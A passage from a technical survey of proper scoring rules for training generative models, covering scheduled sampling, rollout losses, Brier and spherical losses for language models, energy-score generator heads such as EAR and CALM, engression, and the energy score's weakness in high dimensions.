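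Causal order can still work for images. The same paper lists LlamaGen-3B, a causal model of discrete image codes with 3.1 billion parameters, at an FID of 2.18. The gap that Shao and colleagues found may therefore depend on model size and training details.

### Training on the model's own output

A model trained with the stepwise loss always receives true prefixes in training but must continue its own output when it generates. One mistake can produce a prefix unlike any in the training data, and its predictions may then get steadily worse.

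One remedy is to train on the model's own output. Scheduled sampling, which Samy Bengio and colleagues introduced in 2015, replaces some elements of each training prefix with elements that the model has generated. The model must still predict the next element of the original sequence. The share of real elements, $\varepsilon$, falls from 1 to 0 during training. The method contributed to a winning entry in an image-captioning competition that year.

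Huszár (2015) showed in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model* that the objective of scheduled sampling is improper. The problem appears even with sequences of two symbols. When the model's own first symbol replaces the real one, the model must still predict the $x_2$ that followed the real symbol, without seeing that symbol. Its best prediction is then the marginal distribution of $x_2$, whatever the replacement symbol is.

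In the earlier example, let the model now use the first symbol, with step one at its true probability of 0.6. For each visible first symbol $z$, the best probability of $x_2 = 1$ is

$$\varepsilon\, q(x_2=1\mid x_1=z) + (1-\varepsilon)\times 0.62 .$$

| Share of real prefixes $\varepsilon$ | Best $P(x_2=1)$ after a 1 | Best $P(x_2=1)$ after a 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.41 |
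| 0 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

At $\varepsilon = 0$ the two symbols are independent, and a model that can represent the true distribution learns to ignore the first symbol. In longer sequences, Huszár notes, such a model would only need to count positions and could ignore the text so far. His derivation uses the log score, but other strictly proper rules would have the same problem, because they all train the model to match the distribution of the targets paired with each visible prefix, and here the targets are paired with the wrong prefixes.

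Huszár speculated that the captions were good because training probably stopped well before convergence, so that the method improved on maximum likelihood by accident. The proof that the objective is improper applies in the limit of unlimited data and full optimisation, so it doesn't rule out some practical benefit from replacing a small share of the symbols.

Small perturbations of the prefix do less harm, because a slightly altered prefix still contains most of the information about the original. A model that receives only the altered prefix learns an average of the true predictions over all the prefixes that could have produced it. *Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models* (2026) draws several perturbed copies of each true prefix and applies stepwise log, Brier and related scores, to improve predictions after prefixes unlike those in the training data.

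### Scoring rollouts

A rollout is a run in which a model repeatedly takes its own last output as input. Training on rollouts avoids the flaw in scheduled sampling as long as the loss treats the true starting state as the context. The model runs $N$ times from a true state $x_0$, with separate noise in each run. At each later time $m$, the $N$ runs give samples from the model's forecast given $x_0$, and the recorded $x_m$ is a draw from the true distribution given the same $x_0$. The energy loss at time $m$ is therefore strictly proper for that forecast, and averaging the loss over a window of $w$ steps keeps the true process optimal. Scheduled sampling instead scores the prediction from each generated prefix separately, as if the recorded target had followed that prefix.

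Rollouts help when the model can't represent the true process. In the earlier example series, neighbours have correlation 0.5 and values two steps apart are independent. If a model can use only the latest value $y$, its best one-step forecast has mean $0.5y$. Running it twice gives a forecast with mean $0.25y$, but the true mean two steps ahead is 0. A one-step loss doesn't measure this error. Training on a loss over both steps reduces it but makes the first step less accurate.

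Brolly (2026) tested this on simulated turbulence in *Stochasticity and probabilistic trajectory scoring are essential for data-driven closures*. A coarse simulation can't resolve the smallest eddies, so it needs a correction, called a closure, for their effect on the larger flow. The unresolved eddies also hold information about the past that the current coarse state lacks, so no closure based on that state alone can be exact. Brolly's closure is a convolutional network that takes the coarse state and random noise and returns the correction for one two-hour time step.

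Brolly trained the model on 100 simulated years with the energy score, averaged over every step of a rollout, and varied the rollout length from one step to several weeks. He then ran each trained model freely for 100 years. Models trained on rollouts shorter than two days, including those trained on a single step, became unstable before the end. Longer training rollouts improved forecasts at a range of lead times, until the gains levelled off at several weeks, or hundreds of steps.

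Brolly also trained the same network without noise, using only the fit term, the distance to the recorded state, as the loss. He compared each model's kinetic energy spectrum, which is the distribution of kinetic energy over eddy sizes, with the true one by averaging the squared logarithm of their ratio. The last column converts that error into a typical percentage, taking natural logarithms.

| Coarse model | Spectrum error, best window | Typical error in energy |
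|---|---|---|
| No closure | 0.229 | 61% |
| Closure without noise | 0.0560 | 27% |
| Closure with noise, energy score | 0.00367 | 6% |

The closure without noise did best with a window of about 24 days and got worse beyond that, producing flows that were too smooth. Brolly proves why this should happen. The expected squared error at any lead time is the squared difference between the model's mean and the true mean, plus the variance of the model's forecast, plus a constant, so the loss always penalizes variance. In a chaotic system, the state far ahead is almost independent of the initial state, so the best long-range forecast under this loss is the long-run average state with no spread. The same parameters govern every step, so training them to smooth distant forecasts also smooths forecasts for the next few hours.

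A second proposition shows that a strictly proper score has no such bias. At long lead times, its expected loss becomes the divergence between the model's long-run distribution and the real one, plus a constant, so a model with the correct long-run distribution is optimal. The proof assumes that, as the lead time grows, the influence of the starting state on the system fades and the model's forecasts converge to a fixed distribution.

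This is good evidence for scoring rollouts when a model has to run on its own for a long time, although it comes from one idealised system with plentiful simulated data. Even there, the results became noisy at the longest windows, because 100 years contain fewer separate long windows. The loss also scores each lead time separately, so it does not directly test whether the successive states of one rollout are consistent with each other.

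### Brier and spherical losses for language models

With the stepwise loss, a language model can be trained with any strictly proper rule, because the only possible outcomes at each step are the tokens in the vocabulary. In the 2024 paper, Shao and colleagues compared the log score with the Brier score and the spherical score, $p_y/|p|$, where $|p|$ is the length of the vector of probabilities. If the true probabilities are $q$, the expected spherical score is $|q|$ times the cosine of the angle between $p$ and $q$. It is highest when $p$ and $q$ point in the same direction, which makes them equal because the entries of each add up to one.

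When they trained translation and summarisation models from scratch, the models trained with the log score learned fastest and reached the best results on all three datasets. The spherical score came next and the Brier score last. They suggested that the log score has larger gradients early in training, and that the standard training settings had been tuned for it.

The gradients can be worked out. Let $z_y$ be the number that the network outputs for the correct token $y$ before the softmax. The derivatives of the three scores with respect to $z_y$ are

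$$1-p_y, \qquad 2p_y\Big(1-2p_y+\sum_j p_j^2\Big), \qquad s\,(1-s^2)\ \text{ with } s = \frac{p_y}{|p|},$$

for the log, Brier and spherical scores in that order. An untrained model gives all tokens about the same probability. With 32,000 tokens, the three derivatives are then about 1, 0.00006 and 0.006, which matches the order of the results. Optimisers such as Adam rescale gradients, so their overall size matters less than these numbers suggest. But for small $p_y$ the Brier derivative is roughly proportional to $p_y$, so tokens that the model considers unlikely contribute almost nothing compared with those it already predicts well, and rescaling doesn't change that.

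The result reversed when Shao and colleagues trained with the log score first and then switched to another loss. They kept the total number of training steps the same and changed only the loss. BLEU measures the overlap between a translation and a reference, and higher is better.

| Loss at the end of training | English to German, BLEU | English to French, BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Log throughout | 27.61 | 41.92 |
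| Brier | 28.01 | **42.50** |
| Spherical | **28.07** | 42.09 |

The gains were larger for LLaMA, a family of language models from Meta. When the 7-billion-parameter version was trained to follow instructions, replacing the log score with either rule raised its average BLEU over four translation tasks from 17.6 to about 21. For the 13-billion version, the average rose from 20.7 to about 22. Results on open-ended questions were mixed, and the model tuned with the log score was better at writing and role play.

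During fine-tuning with the Brier or spherical score, BLEU and both scores rose while the log score fell sharply. The three scoring rules have the same optimum, so a model close to the true distribution could hardly behave like this. Changing the training score moved the model from one compromise to another, as in the two-symbol example. BLEU is also a weak test of whether the distribution is right, because the translations came from beam search, which looks for one highly probable output instead of sampling.

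The flatness of a score near its optimum also matters. Label smoothing, a common safeguard against overconfidence, gives every token a little probability in the target distribution. Shao and colleagues extended it to all scoring rules and proved that the smoothed scores remain strictly proper for the smoothed target. In their example with 100 tokens, one token is certain before smoothing, which spreads 10% of the probability evenly over all 100. A model that ignores the smoothing gets a log score of $-\infty$, compared with −0.78 for the best model. Under the spherical score, the same two models get 0.9010 and 0.9011. The optimum is still unique, but the spherical score barely rewards reaching it. Adding a log penalty for tokens with too little probability strengthened that reward and improved translation on smaller datasets.

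Later papers have extended this work more than they have replicated it. *Continued Training of Continuous Language Flows with Token Identity Squared Supervision* (2026) applies a Brier-type loss to models that generate text through continuous vectors. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) is the closest later test of the broader claim that rules with the same optimum train different models. In it, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues trained the language model GPT-OSS-120B to state probabilities for real events. The model reasoned in text, gave one probability, and received a reward once the outcome was known. They used reinforcement learning with each of five strictly proper rules as the reward, keeping the data, the number of steps and all other settings the same. The table gives the results on 965 new questions.

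| Reward in training | Log score (higher is better) | Quadratic penalty (lower is better) | Calibration error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | **−0.5132** | 0.1653 | **0.0434** |
| Brier | −0.5185 | **0.1648** | 0.0568 |
| Spherical | −0.5273 | 0.1680 | 0.0538 |
| Beta(2,8) | −0.5223 | 0.1677 | 0.0449 |
| Beta(8,8) | −0.5536 | 0.1731 | 0.0954 |
| No training | −0.5585 | 0.1861 | 0.1099 |

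The log and Brier rewards each did best on their own measure, but the margins are small and the main comparison used one training run per reward. The Beta(8,8) result is clearer, since this reward hardly improved the model's calibration over that of the untrained model, even though it has the same unique optimum as the others. The Beta(8,8) rule puts most of its weight on probabilities near one half, so it penalizes a small error at a probability of 0.1 about 1,300 times less than the same error at 0.5. Only 28.5% of the events in the test happened, and many of the right forecasts were low.

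## Building a generator for the loss

When the elements of a sequence are vectors, the stepwise energy loss needs several samples of the next vector at every position. The usual design, as in EAR and CALM, trains two networks together to produce them. A large Transformer turns the prefix into a hidden state of about a thousand numbers, and a small generative head turns that hidden state and random noise into one sample of the next vector in a single pass.

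*Efficient Speech Language Modeling via Energy Distance in Continuous Latent Space* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach in a speech generator called SLED. Ma and colleagues wanted the head to do for vectors what the softmax does for words, so it had to represent complicated distributions, produce samples quickly and train stably alongside the Transformer. They ruled out Gaussian outputs and diffusion heads for the same reasons as Shao and colleagues, and doubted that adversarial training would be stable enough.

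The Transformer itself hardly changes. On the input side, EAR only replaces the token embedding table with a linear layer. Speech also needs a way to end the sequence, because a space of vectors has no end-of-sequence token like the one a vocabulary can include. SLED therefore computes a probability of stopping from the hidden state.

### Where the noise enters

The simplest way to get a random output is to predict a vector and add noise to it, but then the distribution of samples has the same shape in every context and only its position varies. Adding the noise before a nonlinear layer removes this restriction. For example, a head could output the single number $\max(0, h+\varepsilon)$, where $h$ is the hidden state and $\varepsilon$ is uniform between −0.5 and 0.5. For $h = 2$, the outputs are spread evenly from 1.5 to 2.5. For $h = 0$, half of them are exactly 0 and the rest lie between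 0 and 0.5. For $h = -2$, they are all 0.

EAR's head does this repeatedly. It draws 64 uniform noise numbers, and a linear layer expands them to the head's width, which is 1,024 in the smallest model. The hidden state then passes through a stack of blocks (6 in the smallest model, 12 in the largest). Writing $h$ for the vector that enters a block and $h'$ for the one that leaves it, each block computes

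$$\tilde h = \big(1+\mathrm{scale}(\varepsilon)\big)\cdot \mathrm{LN}(h) + \mathrm{shift}(\varepsilon), \qquad h' = h + \mathrm{gate}(\varepsilon)\cdot \mathrm{FFN}(\tilde h).$$

Layer normalisation, LN, first brings the entries of $h$ to a standard size. The head then scales and shifts each entry. FFN, a two-layer feed-forward network, computes an update from the result, and the gate sets how much of each entry of the update to add to $h$. The scale, shift and gate are linear functions of the noise with learned weights. Because the scale multiplies entries that depend on the context, the same noise can have a large effect after one prefix and almost none after another. A final linear layer outputs the next vector. The head holds about 15% of EAR's parameters.

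CALM's head instead starts with the noise vector and passes it through a series of blocks. Each block mixes in the hidden state through two linear layers, applies a feed-forward layer and adds the result to the block's input. The noise gradually turns into a sample, somewhat as in diffusion but within one pass. CALM has one such block for every four Transformer layers. A block has about $6d^2$ parameters for width $d$, and a Transformer layer of this type has about $12d^2$, so the head adds roughly an eighth to the Transformer's parameters. Shao and colleagues put the head's share at about 10% of the whole model.

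SLED's head uses the noise only to set the scale and shift in the layer normalisation of the hidden state. Ge and colleagues also add noise only in the output layers of their Transformer for brain recordings. Shao and colleagues describe CALM's head as an improvement on EAR's but don't compare the two on the same task, so it is unclear how much the choice of design matters.

### Why only the head runs several times

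The $N$ samples at one position share a context, and all the randomness enters in the head. The hidden state is therefore the same for every sample, so extra samples take little compute in CALM. In the backward pass, each sample's gradient goes back through its own run of the head. The $N$ gradients with respect to the hidden state then add up to one vector, which passes back through the Transformer once.

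The drawback is that a small part of the network has to produce all the variety in the next vector. For CALM, Shao and colleagues suggest trying a more integrated generative Transformer instead.

### Learning rate and noise

EAR's training collapsed after several epochs when the whole model used a learning rate of 0.0008. Because the Transformer was a standard one, Shao and colleagues suspected the head. Training became stable when they cut the head's rate to 0.0002 and left the rest of the model at 0.0008, which supports their suspicion. Lowering the rate for the whole model also worked but made training less efficient. CALM used a single rate of 0.0003, close to the rate that worked for EAR's head.

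The loss may contribute to the problem, though the experiments don't test this. The gradient of a squared error shrinks as a prediction approaches its target, but with an exponent of 1, each distance in the energy loss has a gradient of the same length however small the distance is. The gradient from two samples therefore stays noisy even when the model is nearly right. Smaller steps would average out more of this noise.

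Shao and colleagues also varied the type and amount of noise in the smallest EAR model. The table gives FID, where lower is better. Guidance is a common technique that sharpens images by exaggerating the effect of the requested class. EAR applies it to the hidden state before the head.

| Noise numbers | Uniform, unguided | Gaussian, unguided | Uniform, guided | Gaussian, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
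| 64 | 7.95 | 7.79 | **3.55** | 3.60 |
| 128 | **7.04** | 7.17 | 4.34 | 4.51 |

Shao and colleagues chose 64 uniform noise numbers, the best setting with guidance. Uniform noise had the lower FID in both guided comparisons, but by only 0.05 with 64 numbers. Without guidance, Gaussian noise did better with both 32 numbers (an FID of 9.45, against 9.87 for uniform) and 64. In principle the type of noise makes no difference, because a fixed function turns a uniform number into a Gaussian one and the network can learn that function.

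The amount of noise matters more. Without guidance, each increase in noise improved the images, and 128 random numbers gave the best results. The unguided results are the better measure of how well the energy loss worked, because guidance deliberately moves the samples away from the distribution the model learned.

### Generating in an autoencoder's latent space

EAR, CALM and SLED generate the latent vectors of an autoencoder with decoder $D$. Ge and colleagues likewise first learn latent vectors for their recordings, then train the generator on them.

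Matching the distribution of latent vectors is enough to match the distribution of decoded outputs. Let $Z$ be a vector from the generator and $Z'$ one from the encoder. For any set $A$ of outputs,

$$P(D(Z)\in A) = P\big(Z \in D^{-1}(A)\big),$$

where $D^{-1}(A)$ is the set of vectors that decode to something in $A$. The same holds for $Z'$, so if $Z$ and $Z'$ have the same distribution, so do $D(Z)$ and $D(Z')$. $\square$

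However, the encoder's vectors decode to reconstructions of the data, so even a perfect generator's samples would contain the autoencoder's errors. These errors are small for EAR, whose reconstructed images have an FID of 1.22, compared with 5.87 for an autoencoder of the same architecture that rounds each vector to a codebook entry.

When the latent distributions differ, the size of the loss depends on the geometry of the latent space. Suppose that latent vectors have two coordinates, $a$ and $b$, and that the next vector is certain. A model that always outputs the same wrong vector then has an excess energy loss of twice its distance from the target. If model A is off by 1 in $a$ and model B is off by 3 in $b$, their excess losses are 2 and 6. If the encoder now multiplies $a$ by 10 and the decoder divides it by 10, the autoencoder's reconstructions and each model's decoded output stay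 the same. But the excess losses become 20 and 6, so model B now has the lower loss.

The problem is worse for text because the decoder's last step is to choose tokens. A small error in the latent vector may change nothing, or it may produce an unrelated phrase.

### CALM's autoencoder

CALM's encoder passes the embedding of each token in a four-token chunk through a small feed-forward network, joins the four results, and compresses them into one vector with further layers. The decoder mirrors this structure and picks the most probable token at each of the four positions. The autoencoder processes each chunk without its surrounding text and is trained with a cross-entropy loss on the original tokens.

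An autoencoder needed only ten numbers per chunk to recover over 99.9% of the tokens, but Shao and colleagues found it practically impossible to train a good language model on the resulting vectors. An autoencoder trained only to reconstruct can pack its vectors so tightly that a generator's small errors change the decoded text.

CALM therefore uses a variational autoencoder with 128 dimensions instead. Its encoder outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each dimension, which define the Gaussian from which CALM draws its many targets. A penalty with weight 0.001 pulls each chunk's Gaussian towards the standard normal distribution. The standard deviations settled at about 0.3. Over 128 dimensions, noise of this size moves a vector by about $0.3\sqrt{128} \approx 3.4$, and the decoder still recovers more than 99.9% of the tokens. A generator output that is somewhat off target will therefore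 usually decode to the right text.

At first the penalty did more harm than good. In 71 of the 128 dimensions, the encoder's output collapsed to the standard normal distribution whatever the text was, so those dimensions contained only noise. This noise hurts the energy loss because it makes the right chunk harder to distinguish from a wrong one. For a rough calculation, suppose that each dimension has variance 1 over all text and that the informative dimensions have a standard deviation of 0.3 for a given chunk. Vectors for two unrelated chunks are then about $\sqrt{2\cdot128} = 16$ apart. Two draws for the same chunk are about 4.8 apart if all the dimensions are informative, but 12.3 apart if 71 are noise.

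To fix this, Shao and colleagues clipped the penalty at a minimum of 0.5 per dimension, so the encoder cannot lower its loss by reducing a dimension's penalty further. They also made the autoencoder more robust by hiding 15% of the input tokens during its training and dropping 15% of the latent vector before decoding. They trained the same language model on each version of the latent space and compared the text by BrierLM, where higher is better.

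| Autoencoder | BrierLM of the language model |
|---|---|
| Reconstruction only | 3.99 |
| With penalty | 3.48 |
| With clipped penalty | 4.13 |
| Clipped penalty, hidden tokens | 4.55 |
| Clipped penalty, latent dropout | 4.46 |
| Clipped penalty, both | **4.70** |

The two kinds of dropout contributed more than the variational design. The reconstruction-only autoencoder in this table also gave a usable language model, so the warning about brittle vectors probably applies most to very compact latent spaces.

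A much stronger penalty, with weight 0.1, lowered token accuracy to about 99%, and BrierLM fell sharply. If errors are independent, 99% token accuracy means that only about 96% of four-token chunks are fully correct. Of the latent sizes tested, from 32 to 256, a size of 128 did best, although reconstruction was accurate at every size. Shao and colleagues suggest that a small space is brittle, while a large one stores irrelevant detail that the generator must model. They also used higher dropout rates for larger sizes, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. Doubling the autoencoder's depth or width, or training it on 100 billion tokens instead of 15 billion, made no significant difference.

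### Feeding back tokens or vectors

EAR passes each generated vector straight back into the Transformer through its linear input layer. CALM instead decodes each vector into its four tokens, looks up their embeddings and compresses these into one input with a two-layer network.

Feeding back tokens gave a BrierLM of 4.70, against 3.25 for vectors and 4.40 for the sum of the two. Shao and colleagues conclude that the Transformer has trouble unpacking such a compact vector, even though it contains nearly all the information in the tokens. Part of the gap may arise because the tokens went through a two-layer network and the vectors through a single linear layer, which gave the token version more capacity to process its input. Feeding back tokens also works only when the vectors represent something discrete, which rules it out for most image and speech models.

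### Engression

Ordinary regression problems don't need a separate Transformer and head. *Engression* (Shen and Meinshausen, 2023) trains one feed-forward network $g(x,\varepsilon)$ that takes the predictors $x$ and noise and returns a sample of the response. Every layer except the last receives the previous layer's output and a noise vector, which typically has 100 entries even when the response is a single number. At each training step, the network generates two samples per observation with fresh noise, and the energy loss compares them with the recorded response.

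In theory, the generator needs far less noise. If the response is a single number, one uniform $\varepsilon$ is enough, because $g(x,\varepsilon)$ can be the $\varepsilon$-quantile of the response given $x$.

Shen and Meinshausen study prediction outside the range of the training data. They distinguish noise added after the nonlinear function, $Y = g(X)+\eta$, from noise added before it, $Y = g(X+\eta)$. With noise added before the function, the data can determine $g$ beyond the largest observed $x$. Suppose that $g$ is strictly increasing, the training data cover all $x \le 2$, and $\eta$ has a symmetric distribution on $[-1, 1]$.

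1. The median of $Y$ at each $x$ is $g(x)$, because the median of $\eta$ is 0. This gives $g$ up to 2.
2. At $x = 0$, every value of $\eta$ keeps $x+\eta$ within the known range. The $\alpha$-quantile of $Y$ is $g(\eta_\alpha)$, where $\eta_\alpha$ is the $\alpha$-quantile of the noise, so inverting $g$ gives the noise distribution.
3. At $x = 2$, the $\alpha$-quantile of $Y$ is $g(2+\eta_\alpha)$. Since $\eta_\alpha$ is now known, this gives $g$ up to 3.

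A model that learns only the mean or median of $Y$ cannot use the last step. If the noise comes after the function, the responses at $x = 2$ are $g(2)$ plus noise and contain no information about $g(3)$.

In one experiment, Shen and Meinshausen predicted one air pollutant from another, training only on the lowest quarter of the predictor's values. They tried networks of 3 to 9 layers and repeated each run ten times. Engression's predictions stayed accurate somewhat beyond the training range and then diverged moderately, while predictions from least-squares networks of the same architecture scattered widely as soon as inputs left that range. In simulations, replacing the energy score with other kernel scores or an adversarial estimate of the log score gave broadly comparable results. The benefit therefore seems to come more from learning the whole distribution than from the choice of scoring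 rule, and it depends on noise that acts before the nonlinearity.

Other papers extend the recipe to different statistical problems. *Emputation* (2026) applies engression to missing data, using as many noise numbers as outputs. Holovchak, Saengkyongam and colleagues (2026), in *Distributional Instrumental Variable Method*, estimate the effect of a treatment when an unobserved factor influences both the treatment and the outcome. They use an instrument, a variable that affects the outcome only through the treatment. Their model has two functions with noise inputs. The first generates the treatment from the instrument and feeds it to the second, which generates the outcome, and correlated noise represents the unobserved factor. They prove that a yes/no instrument is enough to identify the separate effects of two treatments if it changes the treatments' distributions beyond their averages and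 some further conditions hold. Two-stage least squares, the classical method, fails in this case because it uses only the averages.

These generators need a lot of data. Sinha Roy, Robert and Dutta (2026), in *Shrinkage prior for implicit generative models*, address this with a prior distribution that pushes most of the network's weights towards zero. They multiply the prior by $e^{-L}$, where $L$ is the total energy loss on the data, and sample networks from the resulting distribution.

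### LIFTS and its learned latent states

Wu, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Latent-driven Imputation and Forecasting for partially observed Time Series (LIFTS)*, train several noise-fed networks at once. Their main application is hospital records, where most measurements are missing at any given time. Doctors may order more tests for sicker patients, so the pattern of missing entries carries information. LIFTS assumes that an unobserved state, such as the patient's condition, evolves over time and drives both the measurements and the mask, a list of zeros and ones that marks which measurements exist.

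The system has five networks, each with its own noise input. The *transition* turns the state at one time into the state at the next, and the *output map* turns a state into measurements and a mask. The *encoder* samples the current state given the record so far. The *smoother* samples an earlier state given the state that followed it and the record up to that earlier time. The *decoder* fills in missing measurements given a state and the recorded values. Each training iteration has four steps, and every loss is a two-sample energy loss.

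1. **Forecast.** From the true record up to each time, the encoder samples a state, the transition moves it forward one step, and the output map produces measurements and a mask. The loss compares these with the next real record and trains all three networks.
2. **Fill in hidden entries.** The algorithm hides a random 20% of the recorded measurements. The encoder samples the final state from what remains, the smoother works backwards through time, and the decoder fills in each record. The loss uses the hidden values as targets and trains only the smoother and the decoder, with the encoder held fixed.
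3. **Calibrate the encoder.** The transition and the output map, both held fixed, generate artificial records whose states are known. The loss trains the encoder to recover the distribution of those states.
4. **Update.** A weighted sum of the three losses gives the gradient for a single step on all five networks.

The loss in the forecasting step needs a distance between incomplete records. Wu and colleagues set missing values to zero, add the squared differences between the values to the number of positions where the masks differ, and take the square root. Without the mask term, a missing value would look the same as a measured zero. They prove that the resulting score is strictly proper for the joint distribution of recorded values and masks. But a mask of hard zeros and ones passes back no gradient, so training needs a smooth substitute.

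The calibration step is included because a good one-step forecast doesn't guarantee a correct distribution over states. If the transition ignores part of the state, for instance, the forecasting loss doesn't constrain what the encoder produces for that part. But Wu and colleagues found no systematic improvement from calibration in preliminary tests, and generating artificial records takes extra computation. They set the calibration weight to zero in all their main experiments and gave the loss for hidden entries a weight of 5.

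Their theorem on recovering the full distribution, including unrecorded values, assumes an encoder that minimises the calibration loss. It therefore doesn't cover the models they tested, whose good results are only experimental.

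## Keeping the loss informative for high-dimensional outputs

Strict propriety guarantees that only the true distribution minimizes the expected loss, but it doesn't determine how steep the loss is around that minimum. For outputs with thousands or millions of values, such as images or weather maps, the energy loss is very sensitive to errors in the mean but only weakly sensitive to errors in how the values depend on each other. A generator can therefore produce weather maps that look plausible at each location but not as a whole.

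### Why the energy score becomes flat

The average distance between two points drawn from a standard normal distribution in $d$ dimensions grows like $\sqrt{2d}$, while the standard deviation of the distance stays close to 1 for every $d$. The standard deviation is 52% of the average distance in two dimensions and 0.7% in 10,000 dimensions. This ratio shrinks because the squared distance is a sum of $d$ terms whose randomness mostly averages out.

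The remaining part depends on very little. If $V_p$ and $V_q$ are the total variances of the two distributions and $\Delta$ is the difference between their means, the average squared distance between a model sample and an outcome is $V_p + V_q + |\Delta|^2$. When distances hardly vary, the energy distance (at $\alpha = 1$, as throughout this section unless stated otherwise) is therefore approximately

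$$2\sqrt{V_p + V_q + |\Delta|^2} - \sqrt{2V_p} - \sqrt{2V_q}.$$

This is zero for any two distributions with the same mean and the same total variance. Correlations affect the energy distance only through the small fluctuations that the approximation leaves out. (If many coordinates are strongly correlated, the fluctuations don't average out, and the approximation is poor.)

The effect already exists in two dimensions. The table gives the excess loss of three wrong models over the true distribution, under the log score and the energy score, when the data are two independent standard normal variables.

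| Model's error | Excess log loss | Energy distance |
|---|---|---|
| First mean off by 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.110 |
| Correlation of 0.43 instead of 0 | 0.125 | 0.011 |
| Correlation of 0.9 instead of 0 | 3.43 | 0.072 |

The first two errors are equally bad under the log score, but the energy score penalizes the wrong mean ten times as much as the other. It even penalizes a correlation error of 0.9 less than a mean that is off by half a standard deviation. The energy distance is symmetric, so the penalty is 0.072 whether the model misses a correlation of 0.9 in the data or adds one that is absent.

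For small errors we can work out how the gap grows with the dimension. Let the data be a vector of $d$ independent standard normal numbers, with average length $m \approx \sqrt d$. One model has a mean that is off by a vector $\delta$. Another has the right means and variances but small correlations $r_{ij}$, and $R^2$ is the sum of $r_{ij}^2$ over all pairs. The excess log losses are $|\delta|^2/2$ and about $R^2/2$, so they are about equal when $|\delta| = R$.

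A second-order expansion of the distance gives an energy distance of $m|\delta|^2/(\sqrt2\,d)$ for the wrong mean. For the wrong correlations, write the difference between two draws as a length times a direction $u$. The correlations change the squared length by a relative amount $s = \sum_{i<j} r_{ij}u_iu_j$ when one draw comes from the model and the other from the data, and by $2s$ when both come from the model. Over all directions $s$ averages to zero, and $s^2$ averages to $R^2/(d(d+2))$. Since $\sqrt{1+s} \approx 1 + s/2 - s^2/8$, the energy distance is

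$$\sqrt2\,m\left(\frac48 - \frac28\right)\frac{R^2}{d(d+2)} = \frac{m R^2}{2\sqrt2\,d(d+2)} .$$

With $|\delta| = R$, the wrong mean therefore increases the loss $2(d+2)$ times as much as the wrong correlations do. The factor is 8 in two dimensions, 204 in 100 dimensions and about 2,000 in 1,000 dimensions.

### Measurements

Pinson and Tastu (2013) examined how well the energy score distinguishes two bivariate Gaussians and derived a bound for larger numbers of variables. Marcotte, Zantedeschi and colleagues ran a much broader test, covering 19 types of error, in *Regions of Reliability in the Evaluation of Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts* (2023). For each type, they took a known distribution as the truth and a forecast that differed from it in one respect, and calculated how often a score would detect the difference. They set the size of each error so that the log score detected it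 80% of the time from 30 observed outcomes, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. They then calculated how often the other scores detected the same error using samples from the forecast.

The table shows the detection rates for the best number of samples, averaged over the dimensions tested. A rate of 0.80 matches the log score, and 0.05 is chance. The CRPS column averages the scores of the individual coordinates, and the variogram score compares differences between pairs of coordinates.

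| Error in the forecast | CRPS | Energy score | Variogram score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All means too high | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.10 |
| All standard deviations too small | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.78 |
| All correlations missing | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Correlations missing within separate pairs | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| One cluster of a mixture missing | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.08 |

The energy score is as good as the log score at finding a wrong mean but poor at finding missing correlations. A score that treats the forecast as Gaussian and uses only its mean and covariance detected the missing correlations in 51% of cases, partly because the test data were Gaussian too. With fewer samples than dimensions, the CRPS and the energy score detected even a wrong mean less than 20% of the time, and they would have needed about 300 outcomes to match the log score's result with 30.

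An experiment on solar power gave the opposite result. Marcotte and colleagues fitted a model to the output of a network of solar plants, treated the fitted model as the truth, and then removed all its correlations. The energy score always detected the missing correlations, while the CRPS performed at chance level. When they instead added a small constant to every value, the CRPS always detected the error, but the energy score did so only 19% of the time. They suggest that the missing correlations were easy to detect. Solar output also has many strongly correlated coordinates, and the Gaussian calculation above is too pessimistic for such data.

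Such tests measure how well a score ranks finished forecasts on a few dozen outcomes, whereas training averages over many thousands of examples. They are still relevant to training because if an error barely changes the expected loss, the gradient that would correct it is small, and noise from minibatches and the generator's samples can be larger than that gradient.

In *Training Calibrated Conditional Generative Models with a Sample-Only Coverage Loss*, Remy, Rossellini and colleagues (2026) examined the loss surface of an eight-dimensional Gaussian model whose mean and spread they could vary in one direction. They gave the mean a parametrisation with a local minimum about two standard deviations from the truth. Near that minimum, the energy score hardly changed with the spread, so a model whose mean is stuck there gets little signal to widen its distribution. Their alternative loss, which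 compares the probability the model assigns to regions with how often the truth falls in them, was much steeper there. The setting is artificial, but it shows that a flat loss can affect the spread as well as the correlations.

### Scoring each coordinate separately

If $u$ is a random direction, the average of $|u\cdot x|$ is proportional to $|x|$. The energy score at $\alpha = 1$ is therefore proportional to the average, over all directions $u$, of the CRPS of $u\cdot x$. In many dimensions a random direction mixes a little of every coordinate, so few directions carry much information about any particular dependence. A designer can instead choose which directions to score, rather than averaging over all of them.

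The simplest choice of projection directions is the coordinate axes, which gives the sum of the CRPS over all coordinates. Up to a constant factor, this sum equals the energy score with the Euclidean distance replaced by the sum of absolute differences. The loss for each coordinate is then as steep as it would be for a single number, however many other coordinates there are. However, the loss does not measure dependence between coordinates. Similarly, the loss of the image model EAR does not measure dependence between vectors that the model reveals in the same step.

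Google DeepMind's weather model FGN (functional generative network) trains with the fair CRPS averaged over individual output values, and still produces coherent maps. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) describes the model, which forecasts the global weather up to 15 days ahead in six-hour steps. Each step outputs six atmospheric variables at 13 pressure levels and six surface variables on a grid of about a million points, for a total of 87 million numbers. Training draws two samples per example and weights the loss by variable.

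All the randomness in one step comes from a single vector of 32 Gaussian numbers. Normalisation layers throughout the network turn this vector into scales and shifts, using the same learned parameters at every position. Changing the vector therefore acts like slightly changing the network's weights for the whole globe at once. ECMWF's AIFS-CRPS also feeds noise into its normalisation layers, but uses separate noise for each location.

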